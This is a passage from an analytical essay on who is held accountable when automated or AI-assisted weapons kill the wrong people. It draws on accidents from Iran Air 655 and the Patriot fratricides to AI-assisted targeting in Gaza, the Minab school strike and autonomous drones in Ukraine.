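In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because the law required them to give it to a driver. Parking tickets don't need a driver, and San Francisco gave Waymo 589 of them in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit, which is a much greater threat to a firm with hundreds of taxis than a traffic fine.

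In both places, legislators had to make the company liable. If they had only abolished the driver's liability, no one would have been liable for traffic offences by driverless cars.

### What a war would lack

Outside authorities could stop all of these companies from doing business. California could take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks, and aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX around the world. But an army usually both operates its weapons and decides whether they are safe to use, so the official who would have to ground the drone works for the same ministry as the commander who wants to launch it.

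Prosecutors charged Boeing and Cruise with misleading a regulator, which was far easier to prove than a crime of causing death or injury. A contractor that lies to an army about its test results can face a similar charge, because defrauding the government is a crime. But if the contractor truthfully reports that its drone errs once in 100 launches, and the army accepts that error rate, there is no deception to prosecute.

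Evidence would be harder to get after a strike than it was in Tempe, where independent investigators had the car's data and a video of the driver's face. The army normally holds the recordings and can classify them, and the burnt-out lorry may be in territory that no outside investigator can reach. Even in peacetime, lawyers for a Therac-25 patient couldn't learn anything about the programmer.

Victims of a strike would also have fewer courts open to them. Benavides's family could sue Tesla in Miami, and Illinois juries have considered Boeing's liability, but American contractor immunity would defeat many claims over a weapon. Britain's 2007 reform, passed after disasters like the Herald's, made it easier to convict organisations of manslaughter, but it excludes combat operations and the preparations for them. So prosecutors couldn't use it if the Ministry of Defence removed a drone's operator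 to save money and lorry drivers died as a result.

Traffic law also assumes that no car should hit a pedestrian, so a collision is itself a reason to look for fault. The law of war permits deliberate killing and tolerates some civilian deaths, so a destroyed lorry is much weaker evidence of fault. And driverless cars cover millions of miles on public streets, where nobody is trying to confuse them, so it is possible to say how often they ought to fail. Fewer people would agree on that rate for a drone in a war.

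The British Act might still be a useful model for assigning duties to an army and its suppliers, but it gives a commander no excuse. The Act protects the person in the driver's seat because that person has handed over the driving. A commander who chooses the weapon, the district and the time is more like a company that sends out a fleet of driverless taxis.

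## Military accidents with automated weapons, 1988 to 2021

Armed forces usually investigate their own accidents, and they have published at least part of their findings on several that involved automated weapons. For each one, we can ask what the machine did, what the last human could see and change, whom the investigators held responsible, and whether anyone was punished.

No machine in these accidents chose and attacked the wrong target without a person taking part in the decision, so the accidents can't show how an army would react if the invented drone destroyed a lorry with no operator involved. They do show how much accountability a person in that role has provided in the past.

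### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

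The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately. Its recordings show flight 655 climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. One operator picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and attributed it to the airliner. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator's equipment was still receiving signals from the area around the airport, because someone had to adjust its range by hand as the airliner moved away, and no one had done so.

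From then on, much of the crew believed that an F-14 was approaching. A petty officer kept announcing that it was descending towards the ship, although the display at his own station should have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that his error was due to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he had made the evidence fit what he already expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him.

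Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. His large screen couldn't show altitude. He held his fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to attack. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it wasn't going to pass close to his ship.

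Besides Rogers, an operator and an inexperienced officer could have stopped the attack by holding up the launch, but both believed they were defending the ship. The operator pressed a button more than 20 times without effect because the officer hadn't completed the authorisation sequence.

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. But an automatic Aegis might not have done better. It would have needed a rule for deciding which aircraft were hostile, and the guidance in force was to label everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A machine applying this rule literally might have shot down a climbing airliner as readily as a diving fighter. In that case, whoever wrote the rule would have been more to blame than anybody on the ship. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, had the guidance corrected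 after the accident.

Fogarty concluded that no American had been negligent or culpable. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) went further and called the accident "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq".

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, one officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, was at fault for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist had censured an officer whose name is redacted in the published papers, but a memorandum released by the US Department of Defense shows that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, directed that this censure "should be withdrawn". Rogers later received a medal for his time in command.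 In *Koohi*, the victims' families lost in court.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, uses software to classify what its radar detects. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must order each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes it in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS as one of the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy".

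Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the soldiers' screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They checked for a signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, received none, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the sky.

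The Patriot crew could probably have saved the Tornado by waiting, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and operators who do that will seldom catch the system's errors.

American and British investigators shared their evidence but emphasised different things. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the mistaken downing of the jet to a failure in its identification equipment. Central Command found that the soldiers had followed the rules and hadn't been negligent, and no one faced charges or discipline.

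The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also lists the equipment fault, but as one of eight contributory factors. Another was that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. The British board also criticised the rules of engagement, the training, and the lack of a second set of identification codes at the battery. Whoever set the criteria had much the same job as the analyst who defines the invented drone's targets, and had far more than a minute to think. The British summary doesn't name that person or their office.

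On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident. A second report offers little protection against error if it comes from similar equipment or from people who have already heard the first.

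Accounts differ on who decided to fire. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and two missiles followed. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, describes an order to make the launchers ready, after which the system fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the last human took the step that made the launch inevitable, possibly without meaning to fire. Central Command decided that nobody deserved discipline. White's father, who had flown in combat, agreed and said he did not hold "these young men responsible".

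The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked beyond the individual crews. It called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", which made sense for defending against a heavy missile attack. But in the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

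When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a system that rarely misidentifies an aircraft will often be wrong when it fires. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft during the war, about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 missions flown. It engaged only nine missiles, so those two aircraft made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. The US Army Research Laboratory called that rate "unacceptable". A general who had seen only the one-in-20,000 figure would have a much better excuse than one who had seen the 18 percent figure. Planners could have predicted before the war that the share of mistaken engagements would be high, since they knew roughly how many aircraft would be flying and how few missiles Iraq had.

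The board also found that the military's encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. The same thing had happened in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that there had never been enough determination to fix the problem. This is hard to describe as a responsibility gap, because people knew about the fault and had years to correct it. The difficulty is finding out which of them should have done so, a question the board's public summary doesn't address.

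The Army's training had also weakened its operators' skills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft "atrophy". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but this would help only if the Army also taught them to use it.

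Such accidents continued despite better human oversight. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Janes reports that both crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a combination of causes, some of them systemic.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. People sometimes cite this as an early case of a robot killing people, because a computer controlled the gun.

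A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in one gun, where the lever for switching between hand and motor operation connected to the mechanism that turns the gun. Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that both the board and the police ruled out negligence and software. If they were right, the gun, unlike Sparrow's aircraft, didn't select the soldiers as targets, so we can learn very little about autonomous weapons from the accident.

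The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister told parliament the fatal burst lasted an eighth of a second. Nobody standing nearby could have stopped it in that time. The eight guns stood in a line 20 metres apart, and technicians had just finished repairing the one that failed. This raises the questions of who checked the repair and whether the army should have allowed live firing with soldiers so close.

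The public can't easily answer those questions, because the army didn't publish the board's report. A later defence minister confirmed that it was complete, but said that the chief of the defence force would brief her personally if she asked, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. Early news accounts contradicted the minister's. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it.

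According to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly, the army gave each bereaved family 6,000 rand from non-public funds for the funeral and other expenses. It announced no punishments. The families got a short explanation, which they had to take on trust.

### Two attacks controlled by people

People made all the decisions in two American strikes in Afghanistan, so comparing these strikes with the automated cases helps show what automation changes.

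On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. The crew meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. According to CENTCOM (2016), the crew and the ground commander both believed they were attacking the right place. The investigators blamed human error, faulty procedures, failed equipment and fatigue. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, these people had time to discover their mistake. The attack lasted about half an hour, and the hospital's staff telephoned American officials during it, but the message didn't reach the crew in time.

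The investigators identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve discipline. They included a two-star general, the aircrew and special forces soldiers (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan. Others received reprimands, counselling or retraining, which could stall or end careers (Burns, 2016, *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic*). Nobody faced criminal charges.

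CENTCOM acknowledged that some of the 16 personnel disciplined over the Kunduz hospital strike had violated the law of armed conflict, but said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. That test is narrower than the one in the Galić case, which arguably covered recklessness. The Kunduz crew may not have been reckless, but an independent prosecutor would at least have wanted to ask whether they were. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry (Eckel, 2016, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*).

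After Kunduz, the military gave condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It also began loading the list of protected sites into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages in flight. The remedy was partly to give people more help from machines, whereas the advice after the Patriot accidents had been to give people more control over the machine.

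The second strike took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport. American drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another bombing, and then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

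General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, although this was easy to miss. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said he was "fully responsible". In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

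### Who was held to account

| Accident | Last decision | Finding on fault | Known sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 (290 dead) | Ship's captain | No culpable conduct by Americans | One censure, later withdrawn |
| Tornado, 2003 (2 dead) | Patriot crew | No negligence by the crew | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 (1 dead) | Command centre, perhaps with an automatic launch | Mistakes at three sites | None |
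| Lohatla, 2007 (9 dead) | Nobody | Mechanical failure | None announced |
| Kunduz, 2015 (at least 42 dead) | Aircrew and ground commander | Errors by 16 people | Reprimands and retraining; one officer lost his command |
| Kabul, 2021 (10 dead) | Commander of the strike team | Errors, but no violation of law | None |

Only the Kunduz attack led to lasting punishment for individuals. People also controlled the Kabul strike throughout and had hours to watch the target, but nobody was disciplined. So having a human at the trigger didn't ensure that anybody was held to account. Because individuals have often faced very little accountability, an army that replaced that human with a machine might lose less of it than critics expect.

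One weakness of that comparison is that most of these deaths resulted from errors, and not everybody who makes a fatal error under pressure deserves punishment. Criminal liability requires more than a mistake, and White's father didn't think even discipline would be fair. A human operator may matter much more when the attack is deliberate, but none of the six cases tests this.

Six accidents are too few to show a trend, and these aren't typical, because journalists and researchers remember accidents that killed many people or involved an unusual weapon. Nobody was punished for the deaths of an American and two airmen from a close ally, all killed by Patriot missiles, so the lack of punishment can't be explained only by the American military not caring about foreigners.

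The findings come mostly from the armed forces that caused the deaths, and their first accounts were sometimes badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that flight 655 had been diving outside its corridor, but Fogarty found it had been climbing inside it. Much of the Kunduz evidence is classified, as is the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot. The Tornado case suggests that a second inquiry can add to the first, since Britain had lost its own airmen and had a reason to look for causes beyond the faulty transponder.

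These inquiries don't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well. The Patriot crew had little real control, as the idea requires, but investigators excused them because they had followed the rules they were given. That was fair to the crew, but the investigators should then have asked who wrote the rules. The public findings list "training", "doctrine" and "criteria" as causes, which is close to the habit Thompson criticised in the September 11 commission.

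In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos offers a reason to keep a human in the kill chain anyway. He describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised his men to shoot, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

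A person, unlike a drone, can sincerely accept responsibility, and one who does so straight away can also explain what he saw and why he believed it, which helps others avoid the same mistake. McKenzie too accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike, but he kept his job until he retired the following year. Thompson's observation that political leaders who "take responsibility" seldom suffer for it seems to apply to generals as well.

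If the army removed the operator, investigators could no longer end their inquiry by finding that the operator had followed procedure. They might look more closely at whoever set the criteria, approved the weapon and ordered the launch. Or they might attribute the deaths to a fault in the machine, as the South African board did.

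## AI targeting and autonomous drones in use, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, armies have automated steps of the kill chain that people still carried out in Kunduz and Kabul. In some systems, software proposes targets and a person approves each strike. Other weapons fly without contact with their operators and choose their targets near the end of the flight. If keeping a last human makes responsibility clearer, it should be easier to tell who is responsible for a wrongful strike when a person approved it. Recent cases only partly support this.

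### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972, a magazine run by Israelis and Palestinians. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

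According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

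An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve the list in about 26 eight-hour days. The operator of the hypothetical drone catches 9 in 10 of the recogniser's errors, but checking a target's sex catches a mistake only if the person marked is a woman.

The error rate also leaves out many of the people the strikes killed. The officers said the army often bombed suspected militants at home and, in the first weeks of the war, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. So a strike could kill a whole family even when Lavender had correctly identified the father as a militant.

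The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on a name despite that rule, so the denial doesn't settle what they did in practice. But Abraham's account depends on six people whom outsiders can't question, and the army hasn't published records of how long approvals took.

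If the officers' account is right, those who approved the targets deserve some blame, since they could have refused names they hadn't examined. But their superiors were pressing them for more targets, and somebody above them had decided that checking a sample of several hundred could replace thousands of individual checks. Somebody also set the number of civilians the army would accept killing. These decisions affected far more strikes than any single approval did. Lavender's approvers were formally in the loop, but most of the choices that mattered were made earlier by people Abraham's article doesn't name.

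### How a school became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff heard bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to pick up their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

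A UN fact-finding mission on Iran later concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), which quotes the mission's report at length, the second missile killed many children who had gone upstairs after the first one hit the floor below.

Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike range from 156 to more than 175. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN mission put the toll at 156 or more. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, gives at least 157, and told the Associated Press it had identified 123 children among them. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Iranian officials said more than 175 died,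 according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest it was fully separate from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. But officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, took the target's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the school as part of the base.

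One American analyst had noticed the change. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises two Bloomberg investigations based largely on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. In 2019 the analyst recorded remarks about the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw them. On this account the military lost the warning, though news reports often say it ignored warnings, and the difference changes who is to blame. An officer who reads that a building is a school and bombs it anyway is far guiltier than one who never receives the message. Whoever kept two unconnected systems is to blame for losing it.

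Planners still had time to discover the mistake. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base was probably on a target list that American staff had built up over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last day or two before an attack. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

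### Fewer people and more targets

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Much of the preparation happened beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to consider the school. But Bloomberg's sources said the demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time for additional checks.

The military had also dismissed or moved most of the people whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, cutting these teams by about 90 percent across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If each review took ten minutes, one person working eight hours a day would need about three weeks to check 1,000 targets, while a team of ten would need about two days.

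Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that cuts under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. These lists record schools, hospitals and other protected places. Bryant said that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. If so, a planner who found no school listed at Minab had little reason to assume that none was there.

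The planners used the Maven Smart System, a program from the American software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and it can suggest targets and help rank them. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day of the war. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours.

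Those officials said some people at Central Command had relied on Maven too much. Users expected it to warn them about old records or contradictory intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that check for reasons to disqualify a target, and these have reportedly caught some errors.

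The new features don't prove that Palantir was to blame for leaving them out. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that armies rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. This would be the kind of requirements mistake that Leveson and Turner considered most common. If nobody asked Maven's developers for a way to catch old records, the officials who wrote the requirements share the blame with the officers who assumed that the program had one.

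### "Humans, not AI"

In March, before any of this came out, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to put it in the database. Software might have caught the error, since even an internet search would have found the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI caused the mistake. It added that Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

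The later reports of overreliance are easier to reconcile with this than the headlines suggest. People, not Maven, had entered the wrong information about a naval base in Minab long before, and other people trusted the software to detect the error. Albergotti's sources point to the analysts who maintained the target list. Bloomberg's sources also point to the officers who used Maven, and to those who decided how quickly the officers had to work and how many people would check the result.

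The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, without any modern AI, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies were out of date. So a slower campaign planned by hand might have hit the Minab school too. Maven probably made it easier to approve many old records at once, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the school would have been on a first-day target list without it.

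In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele objects to separating human error from the software. She argues that if software determines which information commanders see, their duty to verify targets includes checking that the software is reliable. This seems right, and it doesn't require blaming the software. A commander who has never asked whether Maven detects old records has neglected part of that duty, as would one who never asked for a drone's test results.

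Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but we can infer little from that about who was most to blame. Whoever gave final approval may have seen a military target that a lawyer had cleared and Maven had ranked highly, with no sign of a school.

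### Who was reckless?

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that calling the strike a mistake doesn't rule out a war crime. The missiles hit the building someone had aimed them at, so the children's deaths weren't a side effect of an attack on the base. In Bo's view, the failure to verify the target was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible either intended such an attack or accepted the risk of one.

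The part about accepting a risk is more convincing than the part about intent. Somebody who honestly believes a building is part of a naval base doesn't intend to attack children, however careless the belief. Bo also wrote in March, before it was public that an analyst's remarks had failed to reach the planners.

Bo relied on early press reports that AI was unlikely to be the main cause, but also considered what would follow if planners had used an AI system with old data. Bo writes that such systems can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks, so failing to set them up properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. This is hard to reconcile with Palantir's position that identifying poor intelligence wasn't its job. If Maven had a function for this and nobody switched it on, the officers who configured it are to blame. If it had no such function, the officers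 who relied on one were trusting something Palantir hadn't promised.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the investigators had no access to Iran but had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters.

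"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also attributes the awareness to the United States, whereas a court would have to attribute it to a person. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 didn't choose the target. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who did choose it didn't know the building was a school. Those who cut the civilian protection staff knew that fewer people would be checking, but may never have heard of Minab. The government as a whole knew enough to be reckless, but possibly no single official did. The prosecution of the ferry company after the Herald disaster faced much the same difficulty.

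The strongest case for individual recklessness would be against somebody who knew that the records were old and the no-strike lists unreliable, and approved the building as a target without asking for a recent picture. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that, according to the mission, American forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it sufficiently. Accounts based on the Pentagon's inquiry don't mention this commander. If this is right, somebody had a reason to look at the building shortly before the strike, and it would be harder to blame everything on an old database.

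Even then, recklessness might not satisfy Article 30 of the Rome Statute, and neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court. For now, a trial is most likely in an American military court. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the findings couldn't be reduced to "a blameless mistake" and called on the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

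### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Pentagon investigators planned to interview everyone involved in the strike, from the planners and commanders to those who carried it out, Michigan Public reported in March. A preliminary assessment had already found the United States at fault.

On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, but the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. CNN reported that month that the military had delayed its usual intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed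 intelligence review into Iran school strike*. According to Crust News, the same CNN report said that nobody had ever ordered the review.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still hadn't released it. No one is publicly known to have lost a job or been reprimanded over the strike. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others within a year.

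President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that nobody had hit the school on purpose, but also that he didn't think the missile was American. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the State Department dismissed the UN report as not credible, and that the mission had written to Washington three times without getting an answer. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called on the United States to compensate the victims fully.

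The last human in a kill chain can publicly explain a decision only if someone with authority over that person allows it. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul within a month. Nine months after Minab, it still hasn't given the families an official explanation, although there are many people it could question.

### A test on soldiers near Bakhmut

In 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test near the eastern town of Bakhmut. The dead were presumably Russian soldiers, whom Ukrainian soldiers may lawfully kill in battle. So unless the attack was unlawful for some other reason, there was no wrongful harm and no responsibility gap.

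Sparrow would still object, because somebody must answer for the deaths of enemy soldiers too. The Ukrainian officers who ordered the test could say that they chose the place and the kind of target. They could have more trouble answering for the death of a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. A drone that recognises uniforms or vehicles wouldn't necessarily recognise raised hands, and with no link to an operator, nobody could call it off.

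Ukraine also tests drones that choose their own targets in occupied Crimea, where it has reported no deaths from them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was one of about six Molniyas flying together, and a New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), concluded that it had guided itself. Ruberry writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

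The operators apparently chose the petrol station. They loaded images of the terrain onto the drone so it could get there without a radio link or satellite navigation. On arrival, its software was supposed to look for a more precise target, and its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. Machine vision was already common in this war, but mostly to keep a drone on a target an operator had picked.

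The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near a city petrol station and exploded before reaching a propane tank there. The deaths may therefore not have resulted from the software's choice of target. An older cruise missile following a stored route could have hit the same building. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have set off the propane tank, which might well have killed more people.

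The best evidence that these drones chose targets is their code, which listed the kinds of object that the software could recognise and attack. Ukrainian experts could read it because the Russians hadn't encrypted it. The other evidence is much weaker. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and nobody detected radio signals from them. That shows that no person was steering them, but it doesn't rule out that they were flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin inside, a small computer that the American chip maker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It can analyse video in flight, but many civilian robots use it too.

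Only Ukrainian experts and officials have described the code, and Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. The reporters didn't publish any pictures of wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. Investigators may have inferred how that drone worked partly from the intact ones.

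### Who could answer for the deaths

The launch crew are the obvious people to ask. They may have programmed the route or loaded a file that somebody else had prepared. If a drone doesn't transmit, the other side has no control signal to trace back to its crew, and nobody has publicly named them.

Their commander is likely to be more to blame. Somebody decided to send experimental weapons into a city in waves, with no way to call them back. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so by July the commander should have had two months of results. If the petrol station was a civilian object and the commander knew it, sending a drone to destroy it was a war crime whatever the software did next. If Ukrainian forces got fuel there (nobody has shown publicly that they did), the commander could argue that the station was a military target, but would still have to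 justify the danger to customers and passers-by.

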